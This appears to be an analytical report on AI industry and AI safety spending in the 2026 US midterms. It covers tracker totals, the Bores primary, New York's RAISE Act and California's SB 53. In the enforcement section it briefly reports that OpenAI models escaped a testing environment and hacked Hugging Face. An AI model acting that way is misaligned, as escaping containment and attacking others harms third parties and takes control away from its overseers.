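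Shaunna Thomas, the group's executive director, told Curi in October that the election would test whether candidates who took AI industry money and opposed real regulation would lose, and whether people would clearly understand this as a central reason for the loss. Buckhout's defeat fits the first test, but the second is much harder to establish for a Republican who lost by three points to an incumbent in a Democratic year.

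Some Democrats objected to the group because it also opposed members of their own party. They warned that this could help elect Republicans, who would be less inclined to regulate AI. Leading the Future told Curi that an AI bill will need 60 votes in the Senate, and that anyone serious about safety should therefore be looking for support in both parties.

### Individual donors and Tomorrow Together

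Curi reported that AI safety groups and individual donors had together spent $48 million on the 2026 elections by mid-October. The donors included researchers at OpenAI and at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Several said they were less concerned about party or specific policies than about industry money frightening candidates into silence.

Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, started giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. He did not want a repeat of 2024, when in his view crypto money had too much influence on candidates' positions. He gave to Democrats and Republicans who seemed willing to take the risks of AI seriously.

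Tomorrow Together, a new Democratic PAC, supports candidates who favor regulating AI and data centers. It announced $4 million in spending in October and attacked Republicans over AI in close races. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the PAC's preferred candidates won all six races in which it spent money.

### What win counts can show when one party sweeps

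The parties the two groups chose may entirely explain why candidates backed by one group won six races out of six, while those backed by Public First won 10 out of 17. If six Democrats in close races each had an 80 percent chance of winning without any help, all six would win about 26 percent of the time (0.8⁶). At 90 percent, the figure is 53 percent. The real chance of a perfect record was probably higher than this calculation gives, because a national swing moves many races in the same direction.

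Six individual races support this reading, since a candidate's party predicted the result in all of them and the position of the AI group behind the candidate did not. Democrats won in Alabama's 2nd, Colorado's 8th, Florida's 25th, Montana's 1st and North Carolina's 1st districts, and in the South Carolina Senate race. Public First had backed the losing Republicans in Alabama and Florida. Leading the Future had backed the losing Republicans in Montana, North Carolina and South Carolina, and the winning Democrat in Florida.

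Win-loss records in the primaries are weak evidence that voters shared a group's views on AI. In early July, CNBC found that Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and that only Bores had lost. Leading the Future had also backed only one loser. Because the two networks have opposing aims, voters' agreement with them on AI can hardly explain both records. Both probably backed mostly favorites. The records also don't reflect how much a group spent on each race, and Public First had spent more on Bores's race than on all its others combined.

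A count of wins cannot show whether the candidates a group backed did better than expected. A better test would compare them with others from the same party in similar districts. Hiscott and Hendrycks, who welcomed the results, wrote that it was unclear how strongly AI had affected the congressional elections. Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures.

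Win counts can still influence politicians. White predicted in June that whichever side won would use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Carson had used the same idea to reassure elected officials, promising that none who backed AI safeguards would stand alone. After the election, Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reported, although seven of its own candidates had lost.

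## How much was spent, and why the totals differ

Published totals for AI groups' spending on the 2026 congressional elections range from $50.7 million to more than $110 million, mostly because they cover different kinds of spending, groups and dates.

Most of the figures in the press come from two public trackers. Molly White's Tech Influence Watch covers crypto and AI money, while the publication Transformer's tracker covers AI alone. Both use FEC data and cover only federal races. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) gave White's total on election day, and *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) gives Transformer's total from three days later.

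| Total | Date | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $110 million | November | Bloomberg | Groups on both sides; Public First says it spent over $63 million of this |
| $79 million | November 3 | White | Independent expenditures by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats, including primaries |
| $72.3 million | November 6 | Gage, from Transformer's tracker | Independent expenditures by AI super PACs: $27.9 million by industry-aligned groups and $44.4 million by pro-regulation groups |
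| $50.7 million | October 29 | Sledge | Leading the Future and Public First only, in primaries only |

The trackers' totals include the $50.7 million. That is 64 percent of White's $79 million, so at least that share of the AI groups' money went to primaries.

Bloomberg's figure is harder to reconcile with the others. Public First says it alone spent $63 million, which is $18.6 million more than Transformer counted for all the pro-regulation groups together. Unless Public First overstated its spending, the difference must be money that the trackers do not cover.

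### Spending outside the trackers

Both trackers' totals contain only independent expenditures. A super PAC's polling, legal bills and general consulting fall outside them.

These totals also omit issue ads. An issue ad that names a candidate is legally an "electioneering communication" if it runs on television or radio within 60 days of a general election, or 30 days of a primary, and is aimed at the candidate's own voters. The sponsor must report it to the FEC within 24 hours, but not as an independent expenditure, according to Citation Needed's *Frequently asked questions*, which sets out White's methods.

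Nonprofits on both sides had large budgets for this kind of work. Build American AI, an ally of Leading the Future, planned to start its $50 million data center campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. Both figures are budgets, and neither group has to disclose how much of the money it spent before the election.

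Both trackers also omit state races. Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, found that super PACs on both sides of the AI debate were trying to influence these races. White says the AI industry has spent heavily in state races, but every state has its own campaign finance system, and she does not have the capacity to reconcile all 50.

Early in the campaign, Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* put the expected budget of a Meta-backed super PAC focused on state races at roughly $65 million. That is nearly as much as Transformer counted for all AI groups in federal races. The $100 million in the headline is what another group, Innovation Council Action, planned to spend. Neither tracker's total for the whole field reaches $100 million, so Innovation Council Action either spent much less than it planned or spent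 the money in ways the trackers do not cover.

Transfers between committees, such as the $3.3 million that went to Public First's Democratic arm, inflate totals of money raised but not totals of independent expenditures. Transformer's *About This Tracker* lists transfers and independent expenditures separately.

The amount raised can also be much larger than the amount spent. In June, the Tech Oversight Project's *Election 2026* (2026), a tracker run by critics of the large technology companies, listed 17 PACs that had raised more than $237 million and spent about $54 million.

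Reporting deadlines affect the trackers' totals less than other figures. Late independent expenditures must be reported within 24 hours, so the trackers' totals were nearly complete soon after the vote. Transformer's figure was already $72.3 million on November 4, when Gil (2026) cited it in *AI and Crypto's Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly*, and it had not changed two days later. Other spending from the last weeks appears only in the reports due on December 3.

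### Which groups count as AI groups

White and Transformer each decide which committees to include in their databases. White tracks companies that build or deploy AI models or data center infrastructure, and the funds that back them. She also includes executives, senior employees and major investors if their gifts seem connected to their role in the industry, which she acknowledges takes judgment. Transformer uses a curated list of PACs with "known ties to the AI industry".

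The effect is easiest to see in the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, the most expensive AI contest of the year. Sledge put the two big networks' spending for and against Alex Bores at $21.3 million. Stan reported $8.1 million spent against him and about $15 million for him, a total of about $23.1 million. Rogelberg (2026) used a higher figure in the title *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

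An earlier Citation Needed tally put Public First's spending on Bores at $13.2 million. Adding the $8.1 million spent against him gives exactly Sledge's number. Sledge's and Stan's totals therefore seem to differ only in how much they attribute to Public First.

White's count for the district must be close to Rogelberg's. She put the total for three races at $105.6 million. Subtracting about $64 million for Ohio's Senate race and $14 million for Nebraska's leaves between $27 million and $28 million for the district. The extra few million probably came from committees outside the two networks. Gage lists two such committees allied with Public First: Dream NYC, funded by staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street, and You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen.

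You Can Push Back also shows how crypto and AI money overlap. Its donor made his fortune in crypto, but the group works mainly on AI regulation. Trackers would count its spending under crypto if they sort committees by donor, and under AI if they sort them by cause.

### Alliance for a Better Future

The super PAC Alliance for a Better Future is even harder to classify. It supported Republicans in Senate races, spending just over $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine and $171,000 on Ashley Hinson in Iowa. White calls it a "conservative AI group". Gil calls it "pro-AI" in one paragraph and "AI-focused" in another. Gage also calls it pro-AI and lists it as an ally of Leading the Future.

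A coalition with the same name but nearly opposite aims launched on March 23, 2026. It wanted tougher AI laws and stronger online protection for children, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). Its launch statement, the Institute for Family Studies' *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), came with a video of parents telling Congress how chatbots had harmed their children.

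The coalition's policy council draws on nine organizations, including the Family Policy Alliance and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Its chairman is Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative think tank. The Daily Signal's *Pro-Family Tech Coalition Launches to Protect Kids From AI Threats* (2026) reported that the coalition hoped to stop large technology companies from eliminating state protections, and cited Leading the Future as an example of its opposition. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, Littlejohn traces the coalition to a group chat that conservatives formed the previous summer to fight a proposal they found outrageous, presumably the ten-year block on state AI laws.

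The shared name suggests that the super PAC is the coalition's election arm, but this is unconfirmed, and it is unclear who funds the super PAC. The best evidence for the "pro-AI" label is an ad it bought in Kansas. White reported that the ad promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit". That ad could have come from Leading the Future or from a conservative group that wants AI rules but does not want Democrats to write them. Support for Republicans is not conclusive either, since Public First also backed many.

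If the super PAC and the coalition are the same organization, its stated positions put it on the pro-regulation side, and Gage lists it on the wrong side. Until its donors are known, it is safest to leave its roughly $2 million out of both sides' totals.

### Reconciling the two trackers

White's total is $6.7 million higher than Transformer's, although White's is three days older. Late reports cannot explain the difference, because they would make the newer total larger.

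Part of the gap seems to be Leading the Future spending that is missing from Transformer's tracker. In mid-October, Hashim and Irwin of Transformer put the network's spending at $28.4 million. It spent about $2.6 million more between October 26 and the vote, bringing its total to at least $31 million. But on November 6 the tracker showed $27.9 million for the whole industry side. Some of the missing money is in South Carolina, where Transformer recorded $3.2 million for Darline Graham and White recorded nearly $4.1 million.

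Alliance for a Better Future probably accounts for another part of the difference. White counts it as an AI group. Gage used Transformer's tracker for the main networks but relied on White and Gil for the Alliance's spending, which suggests that Transformer leaves the group out.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| White's total minus Transformer's ($79.0 million − $72.3 million) | $6.7 million |
| Leading the Future's estimated spending above Transformer's industry total ($31.0 million − $27.9 million) | $3.1 million |
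| Alliance for a Better Future in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas | up to $2.1 million |
| Still unexplained | about $1.5 million |

The group You Can Push Back spent $977,000 in a Colorado primary. That would account for most of the remainder if White counts the group under AI and Transformer omits it, but this is a guess. It is unclear why Transformer's figure for the industry side was lower in November than its writers' figure for Leading the Future alone in October. Committees sometimes correct their reports, and the tracker automatically replaces the old versions, so a total can fall. Hashim and Irwin may also have included spending that the tracker leaves out.

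### Totals that include crypto or Elon Musk

Several larger totals circulated after the election, and most of the money in them had nothing to do with AI policy. The easiest to misread is $112 million, because it is so close to Bloomberg's figure. Gil, citing White's tracker, gives it as the amount that crypto and AI super PACs together spent on the general election. AI groups had already spent at least $50.7 million of their $79 million in the primaries, so they can account for at most about $28 million of the $112 million. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million on Ohio's Senate race alone.

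Crypto and AI super PACs spent about $250 million over the whole election cycle, with $170.5 million from crypto and $79 million from AI. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the crypto network Fairshake alone spent $154.5 million, nearly twice as much as all the AI groups combined.

The $506 million figure, also in Gil's article, is what crypto and AI companies and their employees gave to political committees of every kind. Much of that money went to parties, candidates and super PACs with no special interest in either industry. Citation Needed's *Money flow* traces the money at an earlier point in the campaign, when the companies and people White follows had given $387.1 million. Of that, $215.8 million had gone to crypto and AI super PACs, which had spent $91.6 million on candidates. In *Tech Influence Watch*, White warns against adding her totals for donations,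 super PAC receipts and spending, because they count the same money at three stages.

In a narrower count in September, the Campaign Legal Center found that AI companies and leading donors had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups. That total includes Anthropic's gifts, so it is not a total for opponents of regulation.

Elon Musk gave more than any other individual. Gil put Musk's contributions at more than $470 million, and Bonk (2026) rounded the figure up in the headline *Elon Musk spent nearly $500 million on the midterms and lost big-time*. Much of the money supported Ken Paxton, the losing Republican in the Texas Senate race. Musk also funded the Senate Leadership Fund, a large Republican super PAC, and his own America PAC.

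Musk owns an AI company, but counting his donations as AI money would multiply the AI total about sevenfold. The trackers' AI totals clearly leave out the groups he funded, since one of them, the Senate Leadership Fund, spent more in Ohio alone than either tracker found for all AI groups. The $506 million can't include all of his donations either, because his $470 million plus the $215.8 million that had already gone to crypto and AI super PACs would come to well over $600 million.

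### Which side spent more

Pro-regulation groups spent more than the industry side on independent expenditures in federal races, $44.4 million to $27.9 million by Transformer's count. Even if the whole $6.7 million gap between the trackers were industry money that Transformer had missed, the industry side would have spent only $34.6 million. Moving Alliance for a Better Future to the other side would not change the order either.

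White's figures do not allow a direct test of this, because she divides the money by party and both big networks supported candidates of both parties. She found that $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. Curi's total for the pro-regulation side was $48 million by mid-October, which also included individual donors.

Over two-fifths of the $16.5 million difference between the sides came from one contest, in which Public First spent about $7 million more for Bores than Leading the Future spent against him.

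It is unclear from the published figures which side spent more on AI across all political spending. Public First's $63 million would be more than half of Bloomberg's total if that total was below $126 million, but the $63 million figure comes from the group itself. On the industry side, Build American AI and Meta's super PAC had about $115 million in cash or expected spending, nearly all of it for issue campaigns and state races. If they spent a quarter of that, it would exceed the pro-regulation groups' lead in federal races, unless nonprofits such as Public First Action spent enough in favor of regulation to offset it.

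## New York's 12th District: Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

AI super PACs spent more than a quarter of their money for the 2026 congressional elections on one Democratic primary in Manhattan. New York's 12th district, a safe Democratic seat, covers Midtown and the Upper East and Upper West Sides. Alex Bores, a member of the State Assembly from the East Side, ran to replace Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked in the technology industry for eight years. He was best known for sponsoring a state law on AI safety, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

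### From the bill to the law

Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes aimed the RAISE Act at the few companies that build the most powerful models. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 identified them by the computing power they used. Each company would have had to publish a safety plan, review it every year, and describe its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Companies would also have had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

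The strictest duty was that a developer could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as the law firm Willkie (2025) summarized the bill. In an interview that November, The Up and Up's *It's the first AI election. But it won't be the last*, Bores said a developer should not release a model that fails the developer's own tests. He compared releasing such a model to what tobacco companies did when they kept selling cigarettes after learning that they caused cancer.

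In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act's text with wording almost identical to California's SB 53 (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025)). Industry lobbyists had argued that state laws should be uniform. City & State (2025) reported that talks stalled at first because Hochul treated her draft as a final offer. She signed the bill on December 19, after the sponsors had won back stricter rules on reporting serious incidents (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025)).

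She signed the law on the basis of an agreement to amend it, and the amended version followed on March 27, 2026. It repealed and replaced the original text, dropping the ban on releasing dangerous models, which has no equivalent in California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describe most of the other changes.

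| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Defined by computing power | Defined by annual revenue above $500 million |
| Penalty for a first violation | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 million |
| Penalty for later violations | Up to $30 million | Up to $3 million |
| Filing with the state | No regular disclosure statement | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years |
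| Cost of oversight | No fee for developers | Developers pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Unlike California, New York could tighten its rules through the new office without going back to the legislature, because the Department of Financial Services can write regulations under the law and may consider additional reporting requirements. New York also kept its own rules on how quickly developers must report incidents and what counts as harm, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

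The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Leading the Future did most of its spending against Bores after New York had weakened his bill and before any company had to comply with the law.

### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

Bores raised $1.2 million on the first day of his campaign in October 2025, apparently a record for a House candidate, Transformer reported. Supporters of AI safety were urging one another to give him the legal maximum. A month later, Leading the Future named him as its first target, arguing that his work on regulation would slow innovation and threaten American leadership in AI. Josh Vlasto, the network's head, later accused him of wanting to give "Albany bureaucrats" control over AI to please "doomer supporters".

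Bores thought the network had announced its plans so early to frighten other candidates and state legislators away from similar bills. If it only wanted to beat him, he told The Up and Up, it would have spent quietly just before the primary and attacked him on subjects that mattered more to voters. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, similarly told Rogelberg that both AI networks were partly sending a signal to other politicians.

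### Advertisements about immigration and AI

Leading the Future eventually attacked Bores on a subject that mattered more to voters. In January its Democratic arm, Think Big, spent $326,000 on a television and digital ad about his former job at Palantir, a data company that has a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). "ICE is powered by Bores' tech," the narrator said, according to a CNN report by David Wright. None of the ad's lines quoted there or in City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) mention AI or the RAISE Act.

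The ad ran after federal agents had killed two people in Minneapolis, and while most candidates in the primary wanted to abolish ICE. It claimed that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from building and selling technology for deportations. Bores said he had never worked on the ICE contract and had kept immigration work out of a Justice Department contract he did work on. He also said he left Palantir because of its work with ICE, although City & State noted that the controversy had begun well before he left. His lawyers wrote to Think Big and the television stations demanding that they stop running the ad, but Think Big refused.

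Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, had donated to the Leading the Future network. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to its Republican arm, not to Think Big, but this was a weak defense because the same network runs both.

Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, entered the race in February with $450,000 in support of Bores. Think Big had by then spent $1.1 million against him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). In the last days before the vote, Jobs and Democracy bought television, digital and newspaper ads, electronic billboards and a billboard truck. White's tracker lists about $3.5 million of its purchases for June 15 to 18. Such filings include an ad's format and cost but not its script, so they don't show how much of this advertising was about AI. Bores's own campaign made AI regulation one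 of its main themes.

Bores's opponents used the money as an argument against him. In a televised debate in early June, Micah Lasher, an Assembly member from the West Side, said he was the only one of the four debaters without a big AI company behind him. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, asked whether the people who regulate AI would be "in the pocket" of the industry. Both also pointed to Chris Larsen, the crypto billionaire whose super PAC was supporting Bores. Bores replied that OpenAI would be thrilled if any of his opponents won, according to City & State's *AI and crypto take center stage at NY-12 debate* (2026).

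By early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* had recorded $186,000 in direct donations to Bores from Anthropic employees. It had also recorded $57,500 from OpenAI employees, even though OpenAI's president had helped fund the attacks on him.

### The result and the money

Lasher won on June 23 with 39 percent of the vote. Bores came second with 35 percent, followed by Schlossberg with 11, the public health researcher Nina Schwalbe with 7 and the lawyer George Conway with 6, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026).

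Think Big had spent about $8.1 million against Bores. Estimates of the spending in his favor differ much more.

| Spending for Bores | Source | Groups named |
|---|---|---|
| About $13 million | NOTUS | Public First |
| About $15 million | Stan | Public First |
| About $18 million | City & State, citing Politico | Anthropic-linked super PACs and Larsen's |
| $19 million | Rogelberg | Super PACs that favor AI safety rules |

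Only the lowest figure, from NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, fits Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the two networks.

The $15 million that Stan attributed to Public First probably includes spending by other groups with links to Anthropic. Lasher said in the debate that Larsen was spending $3.5 million. Subtracting that from Politico's $18 million leaves $14.5 million for the Anthropic-linked super PACs, close to Stan's figure. One of them could be Dream NYC, which had spent $581,549 by early June and would have had to spend about $700,000 more before the vote to account for the rest. This inference relies on rounded totals, but it does not assume any missing spending by Public First itself.

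A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million to help Lasher. Together with Think Big's spending against Bores, that made about $18 million in outside spending that favored Lasher, nearly the same as Politico's total for Bores.

By the time of the debate, groups had spent more than $11.6 million supporting Lasher or attacking Bores, and about $6.4 million supporting Bores or attacking Lasher. Jobs and Democracy had spent only about $3 million by then, so roughly $10 million of its spending came in the last three weeks.

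### Did the attacks defeat Bores?

There is a reasonable case that the $8.1 million campaign against Bores caused his defeat. He lost by about four points, so he would have won if slightly more than 2 percent of voters had switched from Lasher to him. The campaign could plausibly have swayed that many voters, especially since the money against him came earlier than most of the money for him. NOTUS counted the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election, and City & State listed OpenAI among the night's winners.

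The polls give this explanation only limited support. GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026) reported a February survey, and Hart Research's *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026) followed in March. Emerson College Polling polled 425 likely voters in mid-May.

| | Lasher | Bores | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQR, February | 11% | 11% | First, above 16% | 16% | Largest group |
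| Hart, March | 14% | 19% | 22% | 10% | 28% |
| Emerson, May | 22% | 20% | 11% | 10% | 32% |
| Result, June 23 | 39% | 35% | 11% | 6% | |

Bores's support barely changed between March and May, while Lasher's rose by eight points and Schlossberg's fell by half. The attacks may have held Bores back, or former Schlossberg supporters may have preferred Lasher. Different firms ran the polls, and Emerson's margin of error was 4.8 points, so even the direction of a small change is uncertain. Lasher led by two points in May and by four in the final count. The heaviest advertising for Bores and about half of Think Big's spending against him came in the last three weeks of that period, but the margin did not clearly move either way.

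After the result, Vlasto said Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* quoted nothing from him celebrating Bores's defeat. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, took this restraint as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the defeat. The network may also have seen little to celebrate in Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

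### Did they make him better known?

Bores's campaign treated the attacks as an advantage from the start. In November 2025 he thanked the super PAC for its "partnership in raising up the issue" of how to regulate AI. After the primary, Calvin told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress.

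The February poll cannot confirm that claim, because Think Big had begun its attacks in December. Bores had 11 percent in that poll and gained a lot of support during the campaign. But Lasher started at the same level and gained more, although no national AI group targeted him. Much of both men's growth must have come from undecided voters.

Hart's March poll is better evidence that recognition helped Bores. He led Lasher by 38 percent to 24 among voters familiar with all four major candidates, but by only five points among all voters. However, people who know every candidate tend to follow politics closely, and they may have liked a legislator with a technical background regardless of the attacks.

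The publicity also hurt Bores. The attacks drew in Public First and other wealthy supporters, and Lasher and Schlossberg criticized him for that support in the debate. By June, Bores could not easily present himself simply as a candidate who would stand up to the technology industry, because part of the industry was paying for his advertising.

### Local support and a shared position on AI

Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. He had worked for Nadler and had been Hochul's policy director, and both endorsed him. He had won his Assembly seat on the West Side with 53 percent of the primary vote in a field of five, according to West Side Rag's *Micah Lasher Wins UWS/Morningside Heights State Assembly Democratic Primary*. His campaign stressed experience, housing and affordability. National donors who cared about AI had made Bores financially competitive, but Lasher's money was more local.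 City & State (2026) found that in early 2026, 68 percent of Lasher's donations came from Manhattan, compared with 16 percent of the $2.2 million Bores had raised.

Lasher also led among likely primary voters aged 50 and over, by 32 percent to 21, in a June poll by AARP (2026), the advocacy group for older Americans. That lead is much larger than his margin among all voters, so Bores probably did better than Lasher among those under 50.

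Voters had little reason to choose between Bores and Lasher on AI policy. Lasher supports the RAISE Act and a data center moratorium, and he said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from the two big AI companies on protecting "our kids, our jobs, our environment". Rogelberg reported that he pledged to pursue the same regulatory agenda as Bores. She also cited a national survey by Blue Rose Research in which AI ranked 29th among 39 issues, though it had gained more importance than any other.

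Lasher's local advantages explain the result at least as well as the AI money does. He had the endorsements and stronger support among older voters, and outside spending was nearly even by the end. The margin was small enough that the attacks may still have decided the race, but the available polls cannot isolate their effect.

A week before the vote, Bores (2026) wrote in The Nation that a victory would show other politicians that "the spending can be withstood". He lost, so Public First could not use his race as proof of this, and Kovacevich said the network had missed its chance to claim that it had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation. Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress, but the Democratic nomination went to another supporter of his law, who also wanted to halt data center construction.

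## San Francisco: Scott Wiener and California's AI safety law

Alex Bores lost, but Scott Wiener, the San Francisco state senator who wrote California's frontier AI law, won. He will take the House seat of former speaker Nancy Pelosi, who is retiring. His opponent, Connie Chan, was a Democrat who also wanted to restrain AI.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. The bill covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Its main requirement was that developers test these models for safety before release, KQED reported at the time. A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

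The bill would have let the state attorney general sue a developer whose model caused severe harm, or whose negligence posed an imminent threat to public safety. Meta and other companies, including small ones that the bill probably did not cover, warned that such penalties could harm innovation, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Pelosi sided with them, calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and saying it would do more harm than good.

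The state Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, and Wiener softened it that summer, partly in response to suggestions from Anthropic. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it anyway in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. Supporters had chosen the size and cost thresholds because they wanted to spare startups and expected new dangers to appear first in the largest models.

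### What SB 53 kept

Wiener announced a successor, SB 53, in January 2025 with only placeholder text and promised details in about a month, according to KQED's *California Lawmaker Ready to Revive the Fight Over Regulating AI*. Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice. Their report recommended that the state start by making companies disclose more, and Wiener built the new bill around that idea. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

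| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developers write, publish and follow one | Large developers write, publish and follow one |
| Dangerous models | Developers may not release them | No ban, but large developers publish a summary of their risk assessments |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down completely | No requirement |
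| Independent audit | Every year | No requirement |
| Safety incidents | Report to the state within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees | Protection for employees |

Both bills also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups and researchers.

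SB 1047 and SB 53 differ most in what happens after a developer makes a bad decision. Zeff, in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, contrasted SB 1047's liability for harm with SB 53's reliance on transparency and self-reporting. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, wrote that technology industry lobbying had also weakened SB 53.

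Critics said the law lets companies "grade their own homework". Wiener replied that the public and outside experts would do the grading, because everyone could read the companies' safety plans and see which were "cruddy" (Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* (2026)). His answer works only if companies face consequences for a bad plan. The state can fine a company for breaking its own plan, but a company that publishes a weak plan and follows it has largely complied with the law.

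### Enforcement since January 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI had both published compliance frameworks by February, and OpenAI was already denying claims that it had broken the law. The law faced a bigger test in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The likely reason is that the law counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. SB 1047 would have counted a model that raised the risk of critical harm by acting on its own, even if nobody was hurt. Wiener called choosing the narrower law a mistake.

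OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the Hugging Face attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Three weeks later, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of violating the existing law. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control", and the group said it had not done so for its latest models (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This accusation tests SB 53 more directly than the attack does, because the law mainly requires companies to keep the safety promises they publish.

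Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces the law, opened a formal investigation of the attack in August. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He said his team was "looking very closely" at both Anthropic and OpenAI (Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*).

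In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. He called the company a "public nuisance" in the suit, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is a legal doctrine much older than SB 53. It covers conduct that harms a whole community, so the state can use it even where SB 53 does not apply.

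### The race for California's 11th district

The seat was safe for Democrats, but the contest stayed open until November because the top two candidates in a California primary advance to the general election, whatever their party. In June, Wiener received 40.7 percent of the vote and Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, received 29.7 percent, according to *Fake Outrage Season Is Here* (2026) by GrowSF, a local political group that endorsed Wiener.

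Saikat Chakrabarti, a former software engineer, came third. He turned his campaign into a political action committee to support Chan, according to KQED's *Saikat Chakrabarti Launches Campaign to Support Connie Chan's Bid for Congress*. Pelosi, Senator Adam Schiff and the state's largest labor groups also supported Chan. The California Democratic Party, the San Francisco Chronicle and groups that want more housing supported Wiener.

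Wiener won in November, and CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* reported that Chan conceded. Lotz (2026) called the contest a "tight race" in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*. Wiener had led by 11 points in June, so Chan probably won over more of the voters who had supported other candidates in the primary.

### Where Wiener and Chan differed on AI

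They disagreed most clearly over a national data center moratorium. Chan wanted to stop construction until Congress passed comprehensive rules on AI's economic, environmental and safety effects. She told Mission Local (2026) that America could lead in AI "without asking working people and communities to bear the costs". She also signed the AI Pact, a pledge to put people first and hold AI companies accountable, and said she was the only candidate in the race to do so.

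Wiener opposed a blanket moratorium because he thought it could undermine regulation. He argued that AI companies were already building data centers overseas, and that the more they built there, the less leverage the United States would have over them. This argument is weaker for companies based in the United States, which Congress can regulate wherever their computers are, unless the rules depend on inspecting or limiting the computers themselves.

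Scott Wiener proposed conditions on data center construction. His campaign's *AI That Benefits Everyone* called for federal standards to keep data centers from raising anyone's electricity or water bills. New ones would pay a fee toward power lines, and those running on clean energy would get faster approval.

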